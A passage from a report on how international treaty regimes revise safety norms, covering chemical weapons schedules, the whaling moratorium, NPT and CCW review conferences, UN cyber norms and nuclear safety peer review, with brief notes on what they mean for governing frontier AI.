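Guatemala asked in April whether the attack might lead to a change in the annex, and Russia itself asked the director-general to prepare a change. But a change needs a formal proposal from a party, and Kelle notes that the governments calling for action did not fully understand this. Six months passed before anyone submitted a proposal.

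On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, as recorded in OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia replied on 29 November with a proposal in five parts. Two covered some of the same Novichoks, and a third added one more. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated type of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some books had described as Novichoks.

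The Executive Council recommended the Western proposal by consensus in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February the Council voted down the Russian package, mainly because the OPCW's staff had found that its fifth part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April Russia objected to the recommendation on the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the one on the Russian package, so both proposals went to the conference. Without Burundi's objection, the Russian package would have lapsed.

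Russia suggested merging the two texts, but the sponsors of the Western proposal refused. In September Russia dropped the fifth part of its own proposal. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) adopts the rest and mentions consultations among all four governments. The conference adopted both texts by consensus on 27 November. The formalities took a few seconds and ended in applause, according to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), a daily report by a network of campaign groups.

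The director-general notified the parties on 10 December, and the changes entered into force for all of them on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020), almost twenty months after the Western proposal. Without objections, the proposal's two families would have been on the list by about October 2019, so the objections delayed them by roughly eight months. They also gave Russia something to bargain with. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position once other states accepted its proposed additions.

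### What the new list missed

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. At Germany's request, the OPCW analysed his samples and found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz had pointed out in April that one of the new entries named a single compound, while others named whole families. A chemist could make an unlisted close relative of that compound.

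The poisoning was still illegal, because the general-purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. Kelle treats the case as evidence of the limits of lists and recommends that the parties reaffirm the criterion. A norm for frontier AI that listed dangerous capabilities would need a similar general rule to cover unlisted ones, since developers find new capabilities more often than chemists find new nerve agents.

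The new list did not settle the dispute that had prompted it. In November 2026, Britain told the OPCW conference that Russia was the gravest threat to the convention and accused Russian forces of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

### The whaling moratorium

The Schedule to the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) sets catch limits and hunting seasons. The International Whaling Commission, in which each party has one vote, can change the Schedule with three-quarters of the votes cast. A change takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies governments. A government that objects within that time is exempt from the change, and the other governments then get another 90 days to object.

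On 23 July 1982, the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to phase out commercial whaling. Reuters (1982) reports that many delegates cheered the decision. The motion needed three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, which meant 24 of 32, so it passed with one vote to spare. Eight countries still had whaling industries, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, and all of them except Spain voted against.

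An earlier proposal for a moratorium had failed with 14 votes in favour and 6 against, only 70% support. Supporters then gained more votes from new voters than from persuading whaling states. Antigua, Belize, Egypt, Kenya and Senegal had not taken part in the earlier vote but voted for the 1982 moratorium, while Brazil switched from support to opposition.

The International Whaling Commission notified governments of the moratorium on 6 August 1982 (*Amendments to the Schedule*, 1982). Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, and the moratorium came into force for all other members on 3 February 1983, according to the notes in *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had voted against it but did not object, so it bound them.

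For a few years the objectors seemed to be giving way. Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983. At that month's meeting, the commission set total quotas below 10,000 whales for the first time, and an adviser to New Zealand's delegation spoke of the "final disintegration" of the whaling countries' block vote, according to Dekker's *Whaling nations break ranks as end in sight*. Japan withdrew its objection in stages during 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs.

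Japan then hunted whales under an article of the convention that lets governments issue permits for scientific research. In 1989 the commission criticised Japan, Norway and Iceland for planning such hunts. At the same meeting, the Japanese delegate, Kazuo Shima, complained that the moratorium was causing "a lot of suffering", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium*.

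The moratorium was supposed to be provisional. The commission had promised to assess its effects by 1990 and to consider setting other catch limits, but setting any limit above zero takes another three-quarters vote. Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that in 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary". Lifting it would have taken 49 of the 65 votes. Unlike the Hague balloon ban, which lapsed because no conference met to renew it, the whaling ban continues because its opponents cannot assemble the majority to end it.

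In 2010 governments discussed a compromise that would have allowed some whaling under the commission's control for ten years in exchange for smaller catches, but did not agree. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had relied on the convention's research permits.

Norway also hunts commercially, but it remains in the commission because its objection still exempts it. Japan had given up its own exemption under American pressure. A state with a standing exemption has less reason to leave, though domestic politics also played a part in Japan's decision, so it might have left anyway.

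### Why the whaling schedule divided its members

In both the ozone and chemical weapons forums, the members shared an aim, at least officially. The ozone parties agreed that they should stop damaging the ozone layer but argued about dates, exemptions and money. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention had renounced chemical weapons, so Russia could not easily defend leaving a nerve agent off the list.

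The whaling convention's stated aim was to conserve whales so that the industry could keep hunting them. By 1982 many members wanted the hunting to end, and they pursued this through a procedure meant for adjusting catch limits. The whaling states saw this as a change to the terms they had agreed to.

Supporters of the moratorium also argued on technical grounds that a pause was prudent because estimates of whale numbers were poor. The promised review in 1990 is consistent with that argument, but later events make it less convincing as a full explanation. In 1994 the commission accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches, yet it has never used it to permit commercial whaling. If the dispute had mainly been about whale numbers, the method should have helped to resolve it.

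The other two annexes were also easier to change because industry could do without the chemicals. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in most products, and the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichoks, so listing them cost the chemical industry almost nothing. Whale products had substitutes too, but these did little to help whaling crews or coastal villages. Most of the governments that voted for the moratorium had no whalers to compensate.

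The case of methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, suggests that a lack of substitutes is the easier problem to manage. Farmers had more trouble replacing it than refrigerator makers had replacing CFCs. Developed countries still agreed to end its use by 2005, but the parties allowed exemptions for critical uses and excluded quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation from the phase-out. They could do this within the ordinary procedure because exemptions let them postpone the shared aim without abandoning it.

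Written criteria helped the chemical weapons forum separate its technical decision from its political dispute. The annex sets out what qualifies a chemical for Schedule 1, so the Council could reject Russia's package because one part did not meet the criteria, without ruling on who had poisoned the Skripals. Russia could then drop that part without conceding anything about Salisbury. At the same conference, Russia and China opposed the proposed budget, which included money for identifying those responsible for chemical attacks, and the United States requested a roll-call vote.

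The Net-Zero Framework has more in common with the whaling dispute. Its fuel targets are technical, and negotiators could bargain over them. But the American government rejected any international charge on shipping emissions, and moving the charge to a different annex would not have changed that.

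## Review conferences that need consensus

A review conference is a periodic meeting at which a treaty's parties examine how the treaty is working and agree on further steps. The forums for ozone, chemical weapons and whaling can vote when talks fail, but review conferences hardly ever do. By custom, they adopt their conclusions by consensus, meaning that no participant formally objects, so a single state can block the conclusions even after weeks of work.

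The best-known reviews are those of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All the other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five promise in article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but have no deadline. *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (Rauf, 2021) explains that the states without nuclear weapons insisted on regular reviews partly to offset this imbalance.

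Article VIII of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for a review conference in 1975 and let a majority of the parties request more at five-year intervals. Until 1995, each of these also needed a UN General Assembly resolution. The parties then made the five-year cycle automatic, which kept the reviews from lapsing as the Hague conferences had. There have been eleven reviews, and only one was seriously delayed, when the COVID-19 pandemic pushed the 2020 conference to 2022.

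### What a final document does

Since 1995, the parties have usually aimed for a two-part final document that reviews the past five years and sets out what states should do next. Much of the language is ceremonial. In the texts collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the conference "reaffirms", "recalls" and "remains convinced".

A final document is a political commitment. States do not ratify it, and it does not change the treaty. It can show how the parties interpret the treaty, which may matter in a legal argument, but its main use is political. Governments and campaigners can quote it against a state that made a promise in 2000 and had not kept it by 2005.

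Consensus is easier to reach than a unanimous vote because it requires only that no state objects. Suppose 130 states attend, of which 80 like a draft, 49 dislike it but would accept it, and one strongly opposes it. A unanimous vote would require all 130 to vote in favour. Under consensus, the 50 reluctant states need only stay silent. The strongest opponent can still block the draft by objecting, but it may agree to stay silent if it can put its reservations on record.

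The conference president judges whether consensus exists. The United Nations' draft rules of procedure for the NPT conference list the president's power to "ascertain consensus" separately from the power to "put questions to the vote". If all efforts at consensus fail, the rules allow a vote on substance, which requires a two-thirds majority. No NPT conference has adopted a final document that way, because outvoting the United States or Russia on disarmament would not make them disarm.

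### Why nobody amends the treaty

The parties put so much effort into final documents because they have almost no chance of changing the treaty itself. Any party can propose an amendment under article VIII, and a third of the parties can then require a conference to consider it. To pass, the amendment needs the votes of

- a majority of all the parties,
- all five nuclear-weapon states, and
- every other party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the amendment was circulated.

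An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the votes of a majority of the 191 parties, which is 96, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear-weapon states normally hold five of the board's 35 seats, so about 35 states can each veto an amendment. Each can also block it at ratification, because it enters into force only after a majority of the parties, including all of the same states, have ratified it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

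### The record since 1975

The numbers of parties in this table come from MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, by an Indian defence research institute.

| Year | Parties | Final document by consensus? | What helped or got in the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 91 | Yes | Strong leadership by the Swedish president |
| 1980 | 109 | No | Slow disarmament, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
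| 1985 | 131 | Yes | A separate text for the most divisive issues |
| 1990 | 140 | No | A dispute over a ban on nuclear tests |
| 1995 | 178 | No, but three decisions and a resolution | A focus on extending the treaty |
| 2000 | 187 | Yes | Agreement on 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | 188 | No | A dispute over whether the steps of 2000 still counted |
| 2010 | 189 | Yes | An agreed action plan, with the review left to the president |
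| 2015 | 190 | No | A proposed conference on the Middle East |
| 2022 | 191 | No | A Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation |
| 2026 | 191 | No | Iran |

MP-IDSA counts the 1995 conference as a success, although that conference did not agree on a review of the treaty. *The False Binary* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) is stricter and counts only the other four, but it also considers the 1995 conference one of the most important in the series.

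States without nuclear weapons have also blocked texts. In 1990 a compromise on test-ban talks had wide support, but the United States wanted to add a phrase about "step-by-step negotiations", a group led by Mexico refused, and neither side gave way. Committees had already agreed on paragraphs about other subjects, as they had in 1980, but the conference did not adopt them without a final declaration.

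### What the parties agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 the parties had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely, and article X required only a majority. Supporters of indefinite extension had a bare majority before the conference opened, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. They still wanted much broader support, because a treaty with little power to check on its members depends on those members seeing it as legitimate.

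The NPT conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote by recording that a majority for doing so existed. In the same package, doubtful states received a stronger review process, a set of principles on disarmament, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The extension is the most consequential decision any NPT conference has taken, and it was possible because the treaty had set a deadline and allowed a majority to decide.

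The 2000 document turned the vague duty in article VI into 13 practical steps, including a treaty banning nuclear tests, talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and the eventual elimination of nuclear arsenals. By 2005 the United States had a new administration, and its delegation would not accept the steps as a starting point. The 2005 conference, attended by 153 countries, adopted no decisions or recommendations (Johnson, 2005, *Spineless NPT Conference Papers Over Cracks and Ends with a Whimper*). The new administration broke no treaty by disowning its predecessor's promise.

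In 2010 the parties to the NPT agreed on a plan of 64 actions. They could not agree on a review of the past, so the president issued a 122-paragraph review that recorded the disagreements. The Hudson Institute's *The 2010 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2010) warned against treating agreement as a success in itself. One of the review conference's more concrete results was a call for a 2012 conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but that conference never met.

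### The failures of 2015 and 2022

In 2015, the United States blocked the draft final document over its new plan for the Middle East zone conference, which had been promised but never held. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Review Conference Outcome a Warning Sign* (2015) also pointed to deep differences over the slow pace of disarmament. By then, 107 states had endorsed a pledge to work for a legal ban on nuclear weapons, and a campaigner quoted by Common Dreams (2015) urged them to start without the nuclear-armed states. They did, and in 2017 they concluded the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

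At the 2022 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference, only Russia objected to the final draft, over its references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces occupied. The Ploughshares Monitor's *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022) accepts this account but describes it as incomplete, because the parties had been badly divided from the start.

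### The failure of May 2026

The eleventh review conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026, soon after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early to leave more time for bargaining. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that no comparable draft appeared in 2022 until the last week.

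Viet then cut whatever the parties could not agree on, and the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight over five versions (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) lists the main cuts, which were paragraphs on North Korea and on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries, and a reference to the IAEA's principles for protecting the Zaporizhzhia plant.

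The last draft also weakened a proposal to make the nuclear-weapon states answer questions. Earlier drafts would have required them to present reports on their conduct in an interactive session in every review cycle. The last one required this only for the next cycle, in a "private plenary" that would probably have excluded campaigners and international organisations.

One paragraph remained in brackets, which usually mark disagreement. It ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

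Viet chose not to put the draft to the conference, which could have forced the United States or Iran to object in public. "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus," he told reporters. He then sought agreement only on strengthening the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next review is due in 2031, at least 21 years after the last consensus document.

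### Rival explanations for 2026

Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reports that Iran and the United States blamed each other. Neither had to object formally, so the official record does not show which was less willing to compromise.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees the same pattern as in 2015 and 2022, a deadlock over one regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House gives similar advice but cites the 1985 review as a counter-example. Israel had destroyed a safeguarded Iraqi reactor before that review, and the parties still agreed on a declaration. According to Hartwell and Spilman, they dealt with attacks on nuclear facilities in a separate text. Both superpowers wanted an agreement that year, and neither had carried out the attack. In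 2026 the United States was one of the attackers, so it had much more to lose from any wording about attacks.

Disarmament campaigners put more of the blame on the nuclear-weapon states. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, says the five states methodically removed any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. This explains why the draft was weak, but not directly why it failed, since the states that lost those arguments did not block it. It may explain why so few of those states fought to save the draft. Elbahtimy noticed "widespread indifference" to the final text among the treaty's traditional supporters.

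In Panda, Reif and colleagues' *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, offers a broader explanation. He attributes the run of failures mainly to growing discord among Russia, the United States and China. Russia and China also helped to block a procedural text about reviews, not Iran, which supports his view. The Iran paragraph was the immediate obstacle, but the parties might have disagreed over something else if it had been deleted.

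### Conventional weapons: one ban inside, two outside

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 has a more mixed record. It covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a short framework, and separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. The parties adopt new protocols by consensus, so a state that opposes one can block it for everyone instead of just not joining.

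At the first review conference, in October 1995, the parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998. Armies had few of these weapons and did not depend on them, and the United States had changed its policy to oppose them a few weeks earlier. The protocol did not ban the lasers that armies did depend on, such as rangefinders, even if they blind someone by accident.

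Landmines were different, because armies had millions of them. The same review conference failed to agree on mines in 1995, and when it resumed in 1996 it adopted only limits on their design and use. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and they concluded the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's 2006 review conference refused to start negotiating a treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008.

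The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. They supported a weaker CCW protocol on cluster munitions, which would have restricted some older types, but it failed at the 2011 review conference. This time the objections came from states that had already accepted the full ban and feared that a second, looser rule would legitimise the weapons. Consensus can therefore block a weak rule that the major military powers would accept. It is debatable whether this protected civilians, since the powers with the largest stockpiles ended up with no new rule.

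The CCW parties last added a protocol in 2003, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### Autonomous weapons in November 2026

For more than a decade, CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. A group of government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status, before the Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

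In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that wanted the instrument to be legally binding (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

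The conference agreed to give the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said in comments relayed by Yeni Şafak. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and warned that the risks had grown during 2026, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. Both views have merit. The experts can now draft actual rules, and if they use treaty language, only the question of legal force will remain. But the same members will have to decide that question under the same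 consensus rule, and by then armies may depend on autonomous weapons as they once did on mines.

Disputes over procedure also kept the conference from its ordinary task of reviewing how states were applying the convention and its existing protocols. Anews reports that this disappointed Nakamitsu.

### Biological weapons: reports without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its parties have used review conferences to partly make up for the lack of inspections. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. These confidence-building measures are political commitments, and in most years only about half of the parties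 or fewer have reported.

From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol to strengthen the system through declarations and visits to laboratories and factories, and they came close to completing it. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. On the last day of the review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed, the parties agreed only on a programme of annual meetings.

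Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to compliance and verification in 2022, when the ninth review conference put both on the agenda of a new working group on strengthening the convention. The group was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before the tenth review conference, due no later than 2027. In December 2024 its members came close to creating two permanent bodies, one to follow advances in science and one to help poorer countries, but could not reach consensus. A verification system would be much harder to agree on than either body.

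### Does consensus keep the powerful states inside?

Defenders of consensus accept that it produces little agreed text. They argue that a safety norm is most valuable when the states with the dangerous technology belong to the forum, and that those states would leave or ignore a forum that outvoted them. *Three Strikes* (2026), by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, says that no other forum brings all the relevant states together on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. It also cites fears in the 1960s that dozens of states would acquire nuclear weapons; nine have them today.

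The main duties under the NPT do not depend on its reviews. A state without nuclear weapons must still accept inspections after a failed conference, so some diplomats and analysts think that final documents matter less than the headlines suggest. Elbahtimy calls this view "self-soothing", because a treaty also needs its members to keep investing in it, and three failures in a row suggest that they are investing less.

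The record only partly supports the defence of consensus. All five nuclear-weapon states have remained in the NPT, but they would have good reason to under almost any voting rule, since the treaty accepts their arsenals for now and forbids everyone else's. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 even though it could have blocked any final document. The case is stronger for the CCW, whose rules restrict weapons that the major military powers own. Those powers still attend the CCW, but they stayed out of the two treaties that other states made without them.

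Keeping states in these forums has not been enough to keep the rules up to date. The NPT's text has not changed since 1968, its members last agreed on a programme in 2010, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after fifty years. These forums have done best on weapons that few armies had, or when a deadline forced a decision, as in 1995.

Presidents can soften the consensus rule somewhat. Rauf ranks several fallbacks for a conference that cannot agree on a complete document, such as adopting only the plan for the future, or a text that attributes disputed views to "many" or "some" states. The successful conferences of 1985 and 2010 both recorded disagreements. Viet mostly deleted the disputed passages, which shortened his draft but gave the losing side in each dispute less reason to defend it. A text that recorded both positions on Iran might have done better, if Washington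 and Tehran had been willing to accept the inclusion of each other's views.

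## Revising norms that are not legally binding

The final document of an NPT review is a political commitment attached to a treaty. In some fields the safety norms themselves are political commitments, so states can revise them without ratifying anything. States still have to consent, which they do by joining a consensus on a norm's text or voting for a resolution that supports it. A state can then report publicly on how it applies the norm, as AI companies do with some of their voluntary commitments. Under peer review, other governments read the reports, question the state and comment on its answers.

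Endorsement is weak evidence that a government accepts a norm, because its delegation can endorse the norm just by staying silent. Filing detailed reports for ten years and answering neighbours' questions is much stronger evidence.

A revision that is not legally binding can apply the day it is adopted, because there are no ratifications to collect and no period for objections. But compliance is less certain, because a later government can drop the commitment without breaking a treaty, as the United States did with the 13 disarmament steps of 2000, and no court can order a state to comply.

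### Eleven norms for cyberspace

The UN has convened six successive groups of government experts on cyber security since 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. In 2015 the fourth group, with members from 20 countries, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in peacetime. For example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its cyber emergency response teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. They should also help a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack if it asks. Later that year the General Assembly endorsed the group's report, calling on all UN members to be guided by it.

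The next group, with 25 members, broke up in June 2017 without a report. The main dispute was about international law. The United States and its allies wanted the report to set out how the right of self-defence and the law of armed conflict apply to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The 2015 norms survived the failure because they had no expiry date, and states went on citing them.

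In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival processes: another expert group, backed by the United States, and a working group backed by Russia and open to every UN member state. Both reached consensus in 2021, the working group in March and the experts in May. A second working group then met until July 2025, when it agreed to create a permanent forum.

### How the Global Mechanism works

The forum is known as the Global Mechanism. Its official title is much longer, which interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* attributes to political compromise. The first half, on developments in information and communications technologies (ICTs) that affect international security, echoes the title of Russia's 2018 resolution. The second half, on responsible behaviour by states, echoes the title of the American one.

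The General Assembly established the Mechanism on 5 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Each five-year cycle has two two-year phases followed by a review conference (Global Partners Digital, 2026). Each year, the Mechanism holds a week-long plenary and a week-long session for two thematic groups. The first review conference is due in 2030.

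The UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* records the opening message of Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who described the process as permanent, single-track and based on consensus. "Single-track" means that no rival process runs alongside it, as one did from 2019 to 2021. Voluntary norms are easier for a state to accept, but under consensus they don't reduce the number of states that have to agree.

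Companies, researchers and campaign groups can take part if no state objects. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 92 organisations applied in 2026 and states blocked 50 of them. Russia alone objected to 43. An objecting state need not give a reason, and the excluded group cannot appeal. The chair can consult the objecting states for up to three months but cannot overrule them.

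Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*, a Russian newspaper report, says that European countries also used this power, rejecting some Russian groups. It attributes Russia's own objections to the "politicised" views that some applicants had expressed. Hakmeh and Kaspar are more concerned about lost expertise, because many of the excluded groups run networks or respond to attacks. Governments can agree on a norm without these groups, but may struggle to work out what it requires in practice.

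### The first meetings

The organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair for two years. Russia disputed how the UN's disarmament office had handled her nomination. The session ended without agreement on the agenda for the coming plenaries or on who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*.

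The first substantive plenary, from 20 to 24 July, settled its agenda on the opening day. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that López confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the group on helping countries build their defences. Some states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, argued that members should have chosen the leaders by election or explicit consensus.

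States then gave their views on threats, including ransomware, attacks on undersea cables, and AI tools that find software flaws and write convincing phishing messages. They discussed the norms on the second day. Russia and several other states wanted new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, wanted them to remain voluntary. Kommersant still judged the session a success overall, because states had taken the first practical step by setting out the main threats. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the thematic groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

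### Restated, explained, but not reworded

No consensus report has changed the wording of any of the eleven norms since 2015. The experts' 2021 report repeated each one and added several paragraphs on its meaning. For example, it mentioned hospitals, which the pandemic had made an obvious concern, and the technical systems that keep the internet running under the norm on critical infrastructure. This is reinterpretation in the sense used earlier for treaties. A government that had read the 2015 norm narrowly could no longer easily claim that it excluded hospitals.

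The norms came closest to being rewritten in 2018, when the General Assembly voted 119 to 46, with 14 abstentions, for the resolution that created the Russian-backed working group. The resolution contained its own list of thirteen rules, norms and principles. Most came from the 2015 report, but the list rearranged them and added a statement that accusations against states should be substantiated, which the experts had put in their section on international law. The majority could not make the minority use the new list, and the 2021 expert report went back to the original eleven norms.

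Explaining the norms has not settled whether the one about a state's territory is also a legal duty. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that it restates an existing duty, and that states have never applied it. Its main example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which it says have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. But the norm is worded as a recommendation ("should"), and governments disagree about whether international law already requires the same thing. After eleven years of consensus reports, a lawyer still cannot say with confidence whether a state that tolerates such a compound is breaking international law.

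### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, is a binding treaty with very general duties. It relies on peer review instead of inspections. Roughly every three years, each party submits a report on its safety measures and answers written questions from the other parties before the review meeting. At the meeting, the parties split into groups. Each country presents its report to its group, which identifies the country's good practices and remaining challenges by consensus.

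In December 2013, nearly three years after the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, Switzerland proposed amending article 18 of the convention, which covers the design and construction of nuclear plants. In 2014 the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to send the proposal to a special conference. Hans Wanner, the head of Switzerland's nuclear regulator, called this a significant success because the convention is so hard to amend, but warned that the process was not yet finished (ENSI 2014).

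If the conference could not reach consensus, article 32 of the convention allowed it to adopt the amendment with the votes of two-thirds of all the parties, or 52 of 77. Three-quarters of the parties, or 58, would then have had to ratify the amendment before it took effect, and it would have bound only the parties that ratified it.

Russia and the United States opposed the amendment, according to diplomats cited in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). Opponents said ratification would take years and distract governments from improving safety. Wanner thought that the opposition was mainly political, because some governments would have had great difficulty getting the change through their legislatures, and that many countries feared the cost of refitting old reactors. A European diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear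 safety step* said that for some opponents it was "a matter of national sovereignty".

Opponents were right that ratification would be slow, but that did not rule out an amendment. The parties could have adopted a declaration that applied immediately and an amendment that took effect later, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted both fast adjustments and a slower amendment at their 1990 London meeting. Concerns about cost and sovereignty better explain the opposition to an amendment.

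Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the conference, raised the stronger objection that a "two tiered, two speed" system would be a clear loss. If only some parties had ratified, they would have created such a system, with stricter duties for the states that were probably the most willing to refit their plants anyway. The parties had agreed in advance to proceed by consensus, so they never tested whether Switzerland had 52 votes.

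On 9 February 2015, the contracting parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead of amending the convention. The table compares the declaration with the proposed amendment, using the texts in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015).

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New plants | Prevent accidents, limit their effects, and avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off site | Similar aims, plus avoiding early releases and those that need long-term protective measures |
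| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives in order to find and make appropriate improvements | Assess safety regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements |
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratify | Principles to guide all parties, "as appropriate" |
| Start | After three-quarters of the parties ratify | Immediately |

The Declaration is, if anything, more detailed on new plants than the amendment Switzerland proposed. Most of what Switzerland sought and did not get concerned existing plants, where most of the cost lay. Under the Declaration, a regulator can decide that an expensive refit is not reasonably practicable, and other parties can only question its reasoning.

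Wanner nonetheless called the result a success for nuclear safety and for Switzerland. The process had taken less than fourteen months from the proposal, and the Declaration applied to the reports for the next review meeting.

### What peer review has done with the Declaration

The 2017 review meeting treated the Declaration as a separate item. Most parties said their national rules already reflected its principles or would if they started a nuclear programme, according to the IAEA's *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (2017). A few reported technical problems with existing reactors or a lack of guidance. The United States, which had opposed the amendment, answered other countries' questions about the principles.

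The parties then argued at length over how far later meetings should discuss the Declaration. They reached consensus only after three break-out sessions and a proposal for a small working group. Germany also proposed adding the Declaration to the guidelines for the review process, and the guidelines for national reports now cite it.

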